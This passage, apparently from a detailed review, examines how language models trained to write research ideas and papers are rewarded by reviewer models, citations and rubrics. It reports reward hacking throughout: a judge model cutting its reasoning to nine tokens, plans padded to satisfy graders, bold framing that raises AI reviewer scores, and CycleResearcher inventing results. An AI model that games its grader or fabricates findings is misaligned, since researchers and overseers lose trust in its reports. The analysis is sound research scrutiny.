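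For reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained separate reviewer models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, using 3,271 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. For the novelty labels, the team used the novelty scores in 2023 reviews directly. Reviews from 2024 have no such score, so Llama 3 estimated one from the abstract, related work and review comments. Llama 3 also supplied all the feasibility and effectiveness labels, basing feasibility mostly on the method and experimental setup, and effectiveness mostly on the reported results. The reviewer models therefore largely learned Llama 3's interpretation of papers and reviews.

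The team trained the Writer with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which a second model estimates the expected reward and the Writer learns from the difference between that estimate and the actual reward. For each quality they also trained a controller, a matrix W that shifts the Writer's internal activations M:

M′ = M + ε·W·M

Setting ε to 0 leaves the Writer unchanged, and larger values push it harder towards that quality. A small additional network adjusts the three ε values from sentence to sentence, so the method section can favor novelty and the experiment plan can favor feasibility.

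The controllers let researchers measure the trade-off between novelty and feasibility. When Li and colleagues raised the weight on novelty from 1 to 4, the average novelty rating rose from 6.4 to 7.3 and the feasibility rating fell from 6.1 to 4.9. A Writer trained on one overall score, as CycleResearcher was, could gain novelty and lose feasibility in the same way without anyone noticing.

Both GPT-4 and human experts rated the ideas higher after reinforcement learning. With Llama 2 as the Writer, GPT-4 gave the ideas an average overall score of 5.1 after imitation, 5.4 after reinforcement learning and 5.8 with the controllers added. Human experts gave 4.4, 5.3 and 5.6. Training had optimized neither rating, so this is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the reviewer models' own scores. But only 15 experts judged the ideas, which were based on 30 papers, and each evaluation took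 about three minutes. The experts also had to guess whether the ideas would work.

Li and colleagues compared the reviewer models' scores with expert ratings of 90 ideas and found correlations of 0.74 for novelty, 0.83 for feasibility and 0.77 for effectiveness. These are high, but the ideas came from three versions of the Writer, one of which was clearly worse than the others. A reviewer model could get a high correlation partly by giving that version's ideas lower scores. In training, it has to rank ideas from a single version, which is probably harder.

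### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations in place of reviews. They collected 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024 and matched them into 720,341 pairs. The papers in a pair belong to the same subfield and appeared at about the same time, but one has at least eight more citations, and the gap is at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs are from physics and 10% from computer science.

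Tong and colleagues' reviewer model, Scientific Judge, receives the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predicts which has more citations. They trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version from 58.1% to 77.3% and that of the 30-billion-parameter version from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper with the two shown in either order, so random guessing would score about 25%.

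Scientific Judge can also predict review scores to some extent, although it wasn't trained on them. On pairs of ICLR submissions, the 4B version picked the paper with the higher average rating 79.4% of the time and the 30B version 88.5%. But these pairs were easy. Tong and colleagues removed papers on which reviewers disagreed strongly or had little confidence, kept only the top and bottom 10% by rating in each year, and paired high-rated papers with low-rated ones. The median rating gap in a pair was 6.1 points. This shows that citations and review scores agree at the extremes, but a Writer's candidate ideas for one prompt are unlikely to differ that much.

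Scientific Judge writes out its reasoning before each answer, but its reward depends only on the answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained with a similar reward to pick the better of two ideas began to write much longer responses late in training, and its reward dropped sharply. Its responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to give an answer in the right format, and the reward recovered. The researchers call this reward hacking. The recovery also suggests that the model hadn't needed the written reasoning to choose, in which case the reasoning would be a poor guide to why it preferred an idea.

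### Rewarding an idea's win rate

The Writer in Tong and colleagues' system is called Scientific Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It does this eight times for each paper, and the 4B version of Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. The reward for an idea is its win rate:

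r_i = (number of wins for idea i) / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of ideas in the group. Tong and colleagues call this method comparison-based GRPO. As in ordinary GRPO, it then subtracts the group's average reward from each idea's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that idea's text.

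With a group of four ideas there are six comparisons. Suppose that A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The average win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.37:

| Idea | Beats | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | C, D | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0.00 | −1.34 |

This procedure uses every candidate for training, whereas CycleResearcher's discards the middle draft. It also works when verdicts are inconsistent. For example, if C beats A and the other results stay the same, then A, B and C each have two wins. All three get an advantage of +0.58, and D gets −1.73.

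However, the average win rate in a group is always 0.5, whether the ideas are excellent or terrible, so the average reward can't show whether the Writer is improving. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that four nearly identical ideas can produce advantages as large as four very different ones. CycleResearcher's preference pairs have a similar weakness.

Tong and colleagues compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training, using 200 papers as prompts. The trained model won 76.5% of comparisons at 4B parameters and 81.5% at 30B. On papers published after those used in training, it won 76.0% at 4B and 83.0% at 30B.

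Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided these comparisons by majority vote, and no human judged the ideas. None of the three had supplied rewards in training, but they received the same prompt as Scientific Judge, a question about which paper would have more citations. The result shows that Scientific Thinker's gains hold when other language models answer that question. People might have judged the ideas differently, and so might the same three models if asked which idea was more likely to work.

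A control experiment suggests that most of the improvement came from moving the Writer towards what language models already tend to prefer. Tong and colleagues also trained the 30B Writer with an ordinary 4B model as the judge, without training that judge on citation data. This Writer won 73.0% of its comparisons against the untrained model. Measured from a starting point of 50%, that is a gain of 23 percentage points, compared with 31.5 for the citation-trained judge. Training on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 on the later papers. With 200 comparisons in each test, the smaller difference is about two standard errors and the larger one about three, so the citation data probably did help.

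The abstract format may also bring back some of the problem with invented results. Scientific Judge was trained on abstracts of finished papers, and many of these abstracts report how well a method worked. Scientific Thinker is prompted to write an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and the prompt doesn't rule out claims about results. If the Writer adds such claims, Scientific Judge cannot distinguish them from real findings.

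### Grading plans against rubrics

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gives the Writer a narrower task. The Writer receives a research goal with its constraints and writes a plan for achieving it. A person would normally choose the goal, so the reward doesn't have to measure whether the goal is worth pursuing.

From each published paper, Llama-4-Maverick wrote up to three research goals, each with a reference solution and 15 criteria for grading plans. Claude-4-Sonnet cut each list to 10 criteria and picked the best example from each paper. The machine-learning training set contains 6,872 goals. One test goal is to design a system that improves the documentation that language models use when working with software tools. Its rubric requires the system to be fully automated, as the goal states. The rubric also requires the system to prevent overfitting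 by deciding when to stop revising, which the goal doesn't mention.

The Writer started as Qwen-3-30B, and a frozen copy of the same model served as the grader. Goel and colleagues expected this to work because the grader has the rubric and the reference solution, and checking a plan against them is easier than writing one. For each criterion, the grader checks the relevant part of the plan for violations of seven general guidelines, which cover problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. A criterion is satisfied only if the grader finds no violation, and the reward is the share of criteria satisfied.

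A grader that has been given the answer may fill in details that a generated idea leaves out. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a Writer to produce research ideas and let the judge read the original paper's abstract. The researchers found that placeholders in the ideas prompted the judge to fill in the missing content. Goel and colleagues' grader could make the same mistake, though its instruction to check for specific detail should make this less likely.

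In early experiments, the plans became much longer during training. Goel and colleagues say this happened because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion and because language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers. They then limited the final plan to 750 words but left the reasoning before it unrestricted. A plan over the limit loses a full point, so one that satisfies eight of ten criteria scores −0.2 instead of 0.8.

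Both parts of the grading scheme mattered. In tests with a 4B Writer, Claude-4-Sonnet judged that the plans satisfied 12.0% of criteria before training and 29.7% after it. Without the goal-specific criteria, the trained Writer's plans satisfied only 20.9%, and without the general guidelines, 19.8%. Fine-tuning the Writer to imitate the reference solutions lowered the figure from 12.0% to 3.4%, although most of CycleResearcher's ability had come from imitation.

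The reference solutions satisfied only 24.1%, even though they summarize approaches that the original researchers had carried out and published. Goel and colleagues explain that the summaries were vague and left out important details. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means that the rubric can score a detailed, untried plan above a vague description of something that worked.

### What the experts preferred

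Goel and colleagues used human evaluation only at the end, when they recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained 30B models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per assessment, for a total of 225 hours.

The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of assessments, give or take about five percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the same figure as a share of goals. When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. Its average score was 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model. This is strong evidence that the training made the plans look more useful to people in the field.

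The breakdown by criterion is less one-sided:

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without unnecessary complexity | 36.4% |

The experts thought the trained model's plans were more thorough but harder to carry out. One would expect this from a reward that counts satisfied criteria, since each addition to a plan can satisfy another criterion. The guideline on cost was supposed to counteract this, but the grader didn't apply it well.

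For medical papers and recent arXiv preprints, Goel and colleagues used a jury of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet to grade the plans against the rubrics. They report relative improvements of 12 to 22%, although one passage in the results gives 10 to 15%. When the jury instead compared plans under the human experts' instructions, it agreed only weakly with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury is therefore much more useful for comparing averages over many plans than for judging a single plan.

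The jury wasn't fully independent of the training either, because Claude-4-Sonnet had selected the training examples and the team used its scores to decide when to stop training. The human study didn't have this problem, but it covered only machine learning.

A Writer trained on medical goals also improved on machine-learning goals by 15%, and it did better on the arXiv goals than the Writer trained on those goals. Goel and colleagues conclude that training taught the models what makes a research plan good in general. It may also have taught them what language models rate highly in a plan, and the two effects are hard to separate without human ratings in the other fields.

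### When the grader's score stopped being reliable

During training, Goel and colleagues scored the plans with both the Qwen grader and Claude-4-Sonnet, using the same rubrics. Both scores rose at first, but around step 120 Claude-4-Sonnet's score stopped keeping pace with the Qwen grader's, which was still rising. The team describes this as overoptimization, in which further training raises the score but no longer improves quality, and used the version from step 100 for its main machine-learning results, so the experts saw plans from before the scores diverged.

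These curves don't show whether the jury's score would have diverged at the same point, because they include only one of the jury's three members, Claude-4-Sonnet. They also don't show when human preferences would have changed, because the experts compared only one trained version with the starting model.

The scores on individual guidelines help explain the divergence. Both models' scores for specificity rose for most of the run, but after about step 140 only the Qwen grader's kept rising. Example plans from late in training contain more superfluous details, which Goel and colleagues suspect were misleading the Qwen grader. The 750-word limit had stopped plans from growing, but a Writer could still fill them with details that served mainly to raise the grader's score.

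During training, the Qwen grader's scores for cost and effort improved while Claude-4-Sonnet's got worse. The experts' low feasibility ratings support Claude-4-Sonnet's assessment. They also show that stopping at step 100 didn't avoid every problem, because one aspect of the plans was getting worse while the overall score was still improving.

### What each signal can detect

Reviews, citations and rubrics reward different things, and each leaves something out:

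| Signal | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review scores | Whether reviewers found similar work original and convincing | Flaws the reviewers overlooked, and whether this idea would work |
| Citations | Whether other researchers took up similar work | Errors in popular work, and good work that people notice late |
| Rubric items | Missing steps and broken constraints | Whether the goal matters, and good approaches the rubric didn't anticipate |

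A plan might test a new method on data the model has already seen in training. A grader using a rubric could catch this flaw if the rubric has a criterion about separating training and test data, or could notice it under the general guidelines. Reviewers might catch it too, but a reviewer model scoring a short idea may not have enough detail to do so. Citation counts would help least, because a paper with this flaw can still be influential.

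Citations have an advantage over review scores because they reflect what many researchers did over time rather than the opinions of a few people. But citation counts also depend on how many people work on a topic. Tong and colleagues reduced this problem by matching papers within subfields, and Scientific Judge was still better than its untrained version at comparing papers linked to the same faculty member or papers on closely related topics. However, Scientific Thinker can change the topic, so it could raise its win rate by moving towards popular topics.

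Rubrics give the most specific feedback, but they favor the approach the original researchers took. The rubric for the tool-documentation goal requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, though the goal is only to build a system that learns from the model's experience with the tools. A plan that achieved this another way could lose credit. The experts rated 84% of rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, so a good plan might reasonably ignore about one in six.

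All three signals also come from research that someone finished and wrote up. The training data doesn't include projects that researchers abandoned after a week because the method didn't work. A reviewer model trained on this data gets many examples of more and less successful papers, but few of promising ideas that failed completely. It would need those failures most to judge a new idea.

### How ratings changed after the experiments

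The most direct evidence on this problem comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), in which researchers carried out ideas that experts had already rated. The ideas were about ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. The team randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours implementing it and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method.

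A group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average ratings on a ten-point scale before and after the work:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
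| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were rated clearly higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but lower on every measure afterwards. Their overall rating fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It isn't significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on most measures when each review counts separately, but that method treats several reviews of the same project as independent evidence.

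Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the original ideas often assumed the proposed method would work. Once there were results, reviewers could see when it brought little improvement. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the ideas had rarely mentioned.

Some AI ideas had gained credit for proposing experiments that were too expensive to run. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts evaluate a model's responses in different languages, and a reviewer had said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same kind of change to six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. Removing these six didn't change the main result, so they explain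 only a small part of the drop. But they show how a Writer could exploit a score for ideas, since it would lose nothing by promising a large human study, just as CycleResearcher lost nothing by inventing a results table.

None of these AI ideas came from a Writer trained on ratings, so the gap existed before any optimization. Training on ratings of untested ideas could widen it by rewarding whatever made the AI ideas look better than they were. The ratings before execution also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. In most cases they correlated weakly with the ratings after execution, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

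This makes the expert preferences in the rubric study less conclusive. The experts expected better outcomes from the trained model's plans 73.4% of the time, but no one carried the plans out. Si and colleagues' experts had also expected the AI ideas to be more effective. The studies aren't directly comparable, because the rubric study compared two versions of a model on detailed plans for a fixed goal, and its experts had far more information than an abstract provides. Still, they considered the trained model's plans less feasible, and feasibility problems tend to become more serious once someone starts the work.

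Si and colleagues suggest training reviewer models on the outcomes of experiments, so that they can estimate how effective an idea would be without anyone testing it. Li and colleagues' effectiveness model was a rough attempt at this, since Llama 3 based its labels mainly on reported results. A better version would also need records of failed projects. Si and colleagues' 43 projects, which include some clear failures, took over 4,000 hours of expert work, whereas Li and colleagues used 3,271 papers to fit their reviewer models.

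## What the writer learns to optimize

All the Writers described so far learned from scores for text, not from experiments testing their ideas. A Writer can raise these scores by planning better research or by writing in ways that reviewer models happen to score highly.

The evidence on which of these happens is uneven. The way CycleReviewer computes its score certainly rules out some possibilities. Controlled experiments show fairly well which kinds of writing raise scores, but they used other reviewer models. The evidence on how training changed CycleResearcher's papers is limited mainly to average scores and a published example, and it doesn't compare the papers' content before and after training.

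### What the score can depend on

CycleReviewer processes only text, and CycleResearcher invented its results during training. The reward therefore can't depend on whether the results are true, only on what a reader could judge from the text, such as whether the method suits the problem, whether the comparisons include strong competitors, and how confident the authors sound.

Besides the overall score, CycleReviewer rates soundness, presentation and contribution on a scale from 1 to 4. Weng and colleagues report these averages:

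| Papers | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 2.83 | 2.91 | 2.72 |
| Human preprints | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.57 |
| CycleResearcher-12B | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| CycleResearcher-72B | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.55 |
| CycleResearcher-123B | 2.69 | 2.83 | 2.53 |
| AI Scientist | 2.48 | 2.69 | 2.15 |

The 12B Writer's papers score 2.71 for soundness and the human preprints score 2.70, although the Writer made up its results. The soundness score seems to measure whether the experiments would support the claims if they were reported honestly, since a measure of whether the findings were true would put the two groups far apart. This is sensible to measure when authors are honest, but it can't distinguish real results from invented ones.

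The ten AI Scientist papers report real results but score 0.23 points lower for soundness than the 12B Writer's papers. They may describe worse research. Another possible reason is that real experiments often produce small gains and awkward exceptions that need explaining, while a Writer that invents its results can leave these out.

The component scores don't show whether the Writers learned more than polish. Relative to preprints, the 12B Writer does worst on presentation, while the 72B Writer scores higher than the preprints on presentation and slightly lower on contribution. The component scores weren't the reward, either. The 12B Writer's three component scores total 8.01, against 8.07 for the preprints, yet its overall score is 0.12 points higher. CycleReviewer may give contribution more weight than presentation, or the Writer may have learned features that raise only the overall score,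 but the differences are too small to tell. All of these scores were measured after training, so they can't show which component training raised.

### How framing changes scores

The most detailed evidence on what reviewer models respond to comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* They took 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrite every paper along six dimensions of rhetoric, in two opposing directions per dimension. For novelty stance, for example, one version stated the paper's supported claims more assertively and the other more cautiously. Including combined and repeated rewrites, this produced 4,080 manuscripts.

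Five reviewer models scored the originals and the rewrites, and the team compared each rewrite with the original of the same paper. Comparing different papers wouldn't have isolated the effect of rhetoric, because authors with strong results also tend to write more confidently. The table shows the average change in the overall rating, which follows ICLR's scale:

| Dimension | Positive direction | Change | Negative direction | Change |
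|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | More emphasis on reported comparisons | +0.29 | Less emphasis on advantages | −0.30 |
| Novelty stance | More assertive claims | +0.19 | More cautious claims | −0.35 |
| Scope | Broader framing | +0.14 | Narrower framing | −0.29 |
| Contribution salience | Contributions signposted | +0.19 | Contributions woven into the text | +0.05 |
| Technical register | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 |
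| Linguistic complexity | More sophisticated prose | +0.02 | Simpler prose | +0.01 |

The reviewer models mainly rewarded the way a paper presented its own merit. The two versions for evidence framing differ by 0.59 points on average, and the share of ratings of 6 or higher differs by 13 percentage points. For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. Training on scores like these would reward a Writer for dropping its hedges but give it almost no reward for fancier vocabulary, so the usual worry about polished prose is somewhat misplaced.

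In the rhetoric study, framing evidence more favorably raised scores by 0.29 points. CycleResearcher gained 0.24 points from preference training, so a change in framing alone could account for the whole gain if framing affects CycleReviewer's scores in the same way, which no one has shown.

The overall rating mostly rose and fell with the contribution and soundness scores. Under one prompt, changes in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's overall rating had a correlation of 0.79 with changes in contribution but only about 0.17 with changes in presentation. Bolder claims might therefore raise CycleResearcher's soundness and contribution scores without changing its presentation score. The 12B Writer's low presentation score is not evidence that it didn't learn to make such claims.

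### Differences between reviewers and papers

The five reviewer models generally favored the same direction on novelty, evidence and scope, but they differed on whether rewrites scored higher than the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 rated rewrites about 0.2 points lower than the originals on average across all the single-dimension rewrites. GPT-5 mini, under the stricter of two review prompts, raised its rating by 0.78 points when Opus 4.8 had made the evidence framing more favorable. A Writer trained on one model's scores would presumably learn preferences that only partly match those of other models.

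The choice of rewriting model also made a large difference. When Opus 4.8 framed the evidence favorably, ratings rose by 0.32 points under the standard prompt and 0.56 under the strict one, compared with 0.08 and 0.19 when GPT-5.5 did so. The strict prompt told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. It lowered the average rating by 1.36 points but didn't make the reviewer models consistently less sensitive to rhetoric.

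The effects also depended on the score a reviewer model had given the original. Under the standard prompt, favorable evidence framing raised the rating by 1.05 points when the original had scored between 1 and 3, but lowered it by 0.19 when the original had scored between 8 and 10. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may be regression to the mean, since a score that is low by chance tends to be followed by a higher one. The difference between favorable and unfavorable versions was clearest in the middle of the scale, where CycleResearcher's drafts score on average. The effects depended little on how human reviewers had rated the paper's quality.

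### Repeated rewriting

The team also asked the rewriting models to apply all six positive directions at once. When Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, the average rating rose by 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one. With GPT-5.5, the gains were only 0.02 and 0.05. A second rewrite brought Opus 4.8's gains to 0.41 and 0.62, and a third added little. Giving the rewriting model a review of its first attempt worked no better than asking it to rewrite again.

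However, these diminishing returns are weak evidence about training, because the team repeated the same instruction and kept every rewrite, whatever its score. CycleResearcher's training, by contrast, favored the higher-scoring draft in every pair, so even a small advantage could accumulate. Li, Wang and colleagues describe earlier studies in which a program searched for wording that raised the score and found substantial gains.

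One limitation that matters more for CycleResearcher is that the five reviewers were general-purpose models following a prompt, whereas Weng and colleagues had fitted CycleReviewer to human reviews. Fitting could make a model more sensitive to framing, because confident papers in the training data often had strong results. It could also make a model less sensitive, because human reviewers often complain about exaggerated claims and the model would have learned to do the same.

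The rewriting models may also have changed more than the rhetoric. They had instructions to preserve methods, values and findings, but the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, labels, equations and code. The models were also allowed to revise tables and the interpretation of results. Some of the effect of evidence framing could therefore come from altered content, though models this capable probably make such errors fairly rarely.

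### Exaggeration and broken reasoning

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) added sentences to a paper's abstract and conclusion that overstated its contribution without giving any data. GPT-4o's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100. This is consistent with the rhetoric study but adds little evidence, because the team used only one paper and ran five reviews of each version. Two of the five reviews of the exaggerated version gave 85, the most common score for the original. The difference between the averages is about 1.6 standard errors and could well be due to chance.

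A reviewer model that responds to confident claims would be less of a problem if it also noticed when the evidence didn't support them. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested this on nearly 150 papers. They used a language model to map how each paper's results support its conclusions and how the conclusions support its main findings. The model then broke one of these links and edited the text to match. It made three kinds of changes:

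- It changed a finding so that the conclusions no longer supported it, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim or by removing a stated condition.
- It added an outcome to a conclusion that the experiments hadn't produced, such as a further improvement of 7% on top of a reported 5%.
- It weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusions drawn from it in place. In one paper, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

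For comparison, the model also made edits that left the reasoning intact, such as switching between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling. These show how much a review changes after a harmless edit. Dycke and Gurevych checked whether reviews of the flawed versions were, on average, more critical, more concerned with soundness or lower in score, without requiring every review to mention the flaw. They found no significant effect.

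This doesn't show that the effect is zero. Some of the edits also made the claims bolder, and if the reviewer models raised scores for boldness and lowered them for the broken reasoning, the two changes could have partly cancelled out. But that wouldn't explain the weakened results. The finding also fits Fang and colleagues' test, in which a retrained version of CycleReviewer's design missed nearly all the planted errors.

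Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *BadScientist* that language-model reviewers often gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance, even when they had raised integrity concerns.

If CycleReviewer has the same weaknesses, the Writer would learn confident framing from the preference pairs much more effectively than careful reasoning. Training could then change how the Writer makes claims without changing how it plans experiments.

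### What training may have taught CycleResearcher

Weng and colleagues believe their Writer learned "genuine research capabilities", because a second reviewer model gave its papers nearly the same scores. (The next section examines that test.) Another reason to take this possibility seriously is that much of what makes research good is visible in the text. A reader can notice that a paper leaves out an obvious competing method, or that its experiment can't answer its question. Human reviewers complain about these things, so a model fitted to their reviews could learn to give lower scores for them.

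The length limit during preference training also supports this argument, because it mostly cut off the later parts of the drafts. Much of the training therefore raised or lowered the probability of research plans, which people could use even though the results that followed were invented. If high-scoring drafts tended to have better plans, the Writer would have learned something useful about planning research.

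The same training procedure can also be read as teaching CycleResearcher to resemble accepted papers. Imitation and preference training both favor text that looks like a well-received paper, and CycleResearcher could invent the results such a paper would have. The rhetoric study suggests it could also score higher by describing those results more favorably.

In their discussion of limitations, Weng and colleagues warn that the Writer could exploit weaknesses in CycleReviewer without improving the research, for example by focusing on "superficial aspects of writing" or by repeating patterns that CycleReviewer overrates. They connect this risk to the two models not updating together, and they propose updating them together in future work. They don't report finding such exploitation in the Writer's papers.

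In the clearest documented case of a trained Writer changing, Goel and colleagues' Writer produced longer and longer research plans until the team imposed a limit. CycleResearcher had a different grader and a much longer task, so it may not have changed in the same way.

### A published example

CycleResearcher's example paper with real experiments studies grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns to handle new examples. The paper proposes characterizing grokking by the generalization gap, the difference between the network's training and validation loss. In several places, the 12B Writer's analysis of the measured results contradicts the paper's tables.

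One experiment compares three ways of setting the network's initial weights:

| Initialization | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.46 | 7.81 | 7.36 |
| Structured | 0.23 | 5.41 | 5.18 |
| Tuned | 0.001 | 14.06 | 14.05 |

The paper says that random and structured initialization had larger gaps than tuned initialization, but tuned initialization had by far the largest. It also says that weight decay, a method for discouraging overfitting, improved validation accuracy, although its table shows 1.5% accuracy without any such method and 0.5% with weight decay. It reports a higher peak gap for larger models, while the table gives 4.70 for the large model and 4.74 for the small one. The discussion still says the results "clearly establish a strong relationship" between the gap's shape and grokking.

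These are serious errors of a kind that reviewer models seem to miss. A paper can sound well supported while its tables contradict it, and if CycleReviewer missed the contradictions, its scores did not discourage the Writer from producing them. The preference stage may also have given CycleResearcher little training in interpreting results that contradict its argument, because it invented the results in those drafts and could always make them fit.

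However, this example is a single paper, so it can't show what preference training did. The Writer might have made the same mistakes after imitation alone, and there is no version written from the same results by the model before preference training to compare it with.

### Comparing papers before and after training

Such a comparison would need many papers but wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could take reference lists from Research-14k's test set and give the same lists to the 12B Writer before preference training and after each round, with the same sampling settings. If scores for individual papers have a standard deviation of 0.7, and each version writes one draft for each of 400 lists, the estimated average score difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.05 points. That should be small enough to measure a gain of 0.24.

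The researchers could then measure how the text had changed:

| Feature | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Claims | Number of claims to novelty or superiority per thousand words |
| Hedging | Share of claims that state a condition, limit or doubt |
| Length | Number of words, tables and ablation studies |
| Reported gains | Average improvement over the best competing method, and share of datasets where the new method wins |
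| Design flaws | Missing controls, unfair comparisons and conclusions that the results don't support |

Automatic tools could handle most of the first four. Experts would need to check for design flaws by reading the papers without knowing which version wrote them, since reviewer models have done poorly at finding such flaws.

Reported gains would be especially informative because the Writer invents its results both before and after training. If the average improvement over competing methods rose from 3% to 6%, this would show that the Writer had learned to report more impressive numbers, not that its methods worked better. A fall in design flaws would be the best evidence for Weng and colleagues' view, particularly if the claims and reported gains stayed about the same.

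Training could change both the Writer's research plans and its framing, so the researchers would need to find out which changes raised the score. They could take papers from the trained Writer, restore the earlier level of hedging and emphasis without changing the research plan, and have CycleReviewer score them again. If most of the 0.24-point gain disappeared, most of it had come from framing. They could also do the reverse and put the earlier model's plans into the trained Writer's style. Harmless edits like those Dycke and Gurevych used would show how much the score moves after any change to the text.

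A final control would be a Writer trained by the same procedure, but with a coin flip choosing the preferred draft in each pair. Training a model on its own drafts can change its writing even when the preferences carry no information, for instance by making common phrases more common. Any change that also appeared in this Writer would come from the procedure rather than from CycleReviewer's scores.

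## Testing the gains with other reviewers and with people

A gain in reviewer score is more convincing if it also appears with reviewers who gave no rewards in training. To check for this, Weng and colleagues had a second reviewer model score CycleResearcher's papers and asked three human experts to rate papers that CycleReviewer had selected.

### A second reviewer model

For the second reviewer model, the team fine-tuned Mistral-Large-2 on the Review-5k test set, the 782 papers they had kept out of CycleReviewer's training. It scored the Writer's papers slightly lower than CycleReviewer did:

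| Reviewer model | Average lowest score | Average highest score | Average score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 3.52 | 6.72 | 5.36 | 31.07% |
| Second reviewer model | 3.38 | 6.65 | 5.29 | 28.65% |

Weng and colleagues consider these differences minor and conclude that the Writer learned real research skills and didn't merely exploit CycleReviewer. They report a difference of 0.14 in average score, but that figure is the difference in the lowest-score column. The averages differ by 0.07, so the error makes their case look weaker than it is.

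The test does rule out one kind of exploitation. CycleReviewer must have some quirks from the particular papers it trained on, and a Writer that had learned to exploit only those quirks would have lost more than 0.07 points when scored by a model trained on different papers.

But the two reviewer models share a base model, Mistral-Large-2, and all their training reviews come from ICLR 2024. If Mistral-Large-2 tends to miss contradictions between a table and the text, both reviewer models probably miss them too. If ICLR reviewers that year gave too much credit for long ablation studies, both models learned to do the same. A Writer could exploit any of these shared errors and still score well on the test.

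The test also lacks a baseline, because the second model didn't score papers from the Writer before reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell from the published table how much of the 0.24-point gain carried over to the second model. A score of 5.05 for the earlier papers would mean that all of it did, while 5.29 would mean that none of it did.

There are also no scores from the second model for human preprints or for AI Scientist's papers, so we don't know whether it can tell good papers from bad ones. It had less than a fifth of CycleReviewer's training data, and Weng and colleagues don't report its accuracy. If it had mostly learned to predict scores near its training average of 5.53, it would have given CycleResearcher's papers about 5.3 whatever they contained. Scoring a few hundred papers from the earlier Writer would have answered most of these questions with little extra work.

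### The best of a hundred drafts

Weng and colleagues also raised the reviewer score without further training by using best-of-n selection. The 12B Writer generates n papers, CycleReviewer scores them, and the team keeps the highest-scoring one. Increasing n from 1 to 100 raised the average score from 5.36 to 7.02, above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gives accepted conference papers. The average score from the harshest simulated reviewer rose from 3.52 to 6.01, which is close to acceptance.

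Selection therefore added 1.66 points, about seven times as much as reinforcement learning. Ordinary variation among drafts is enough to produce this gain. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 1.66 implies a standard deviation of about 0.66 in the scores of individual drafts.

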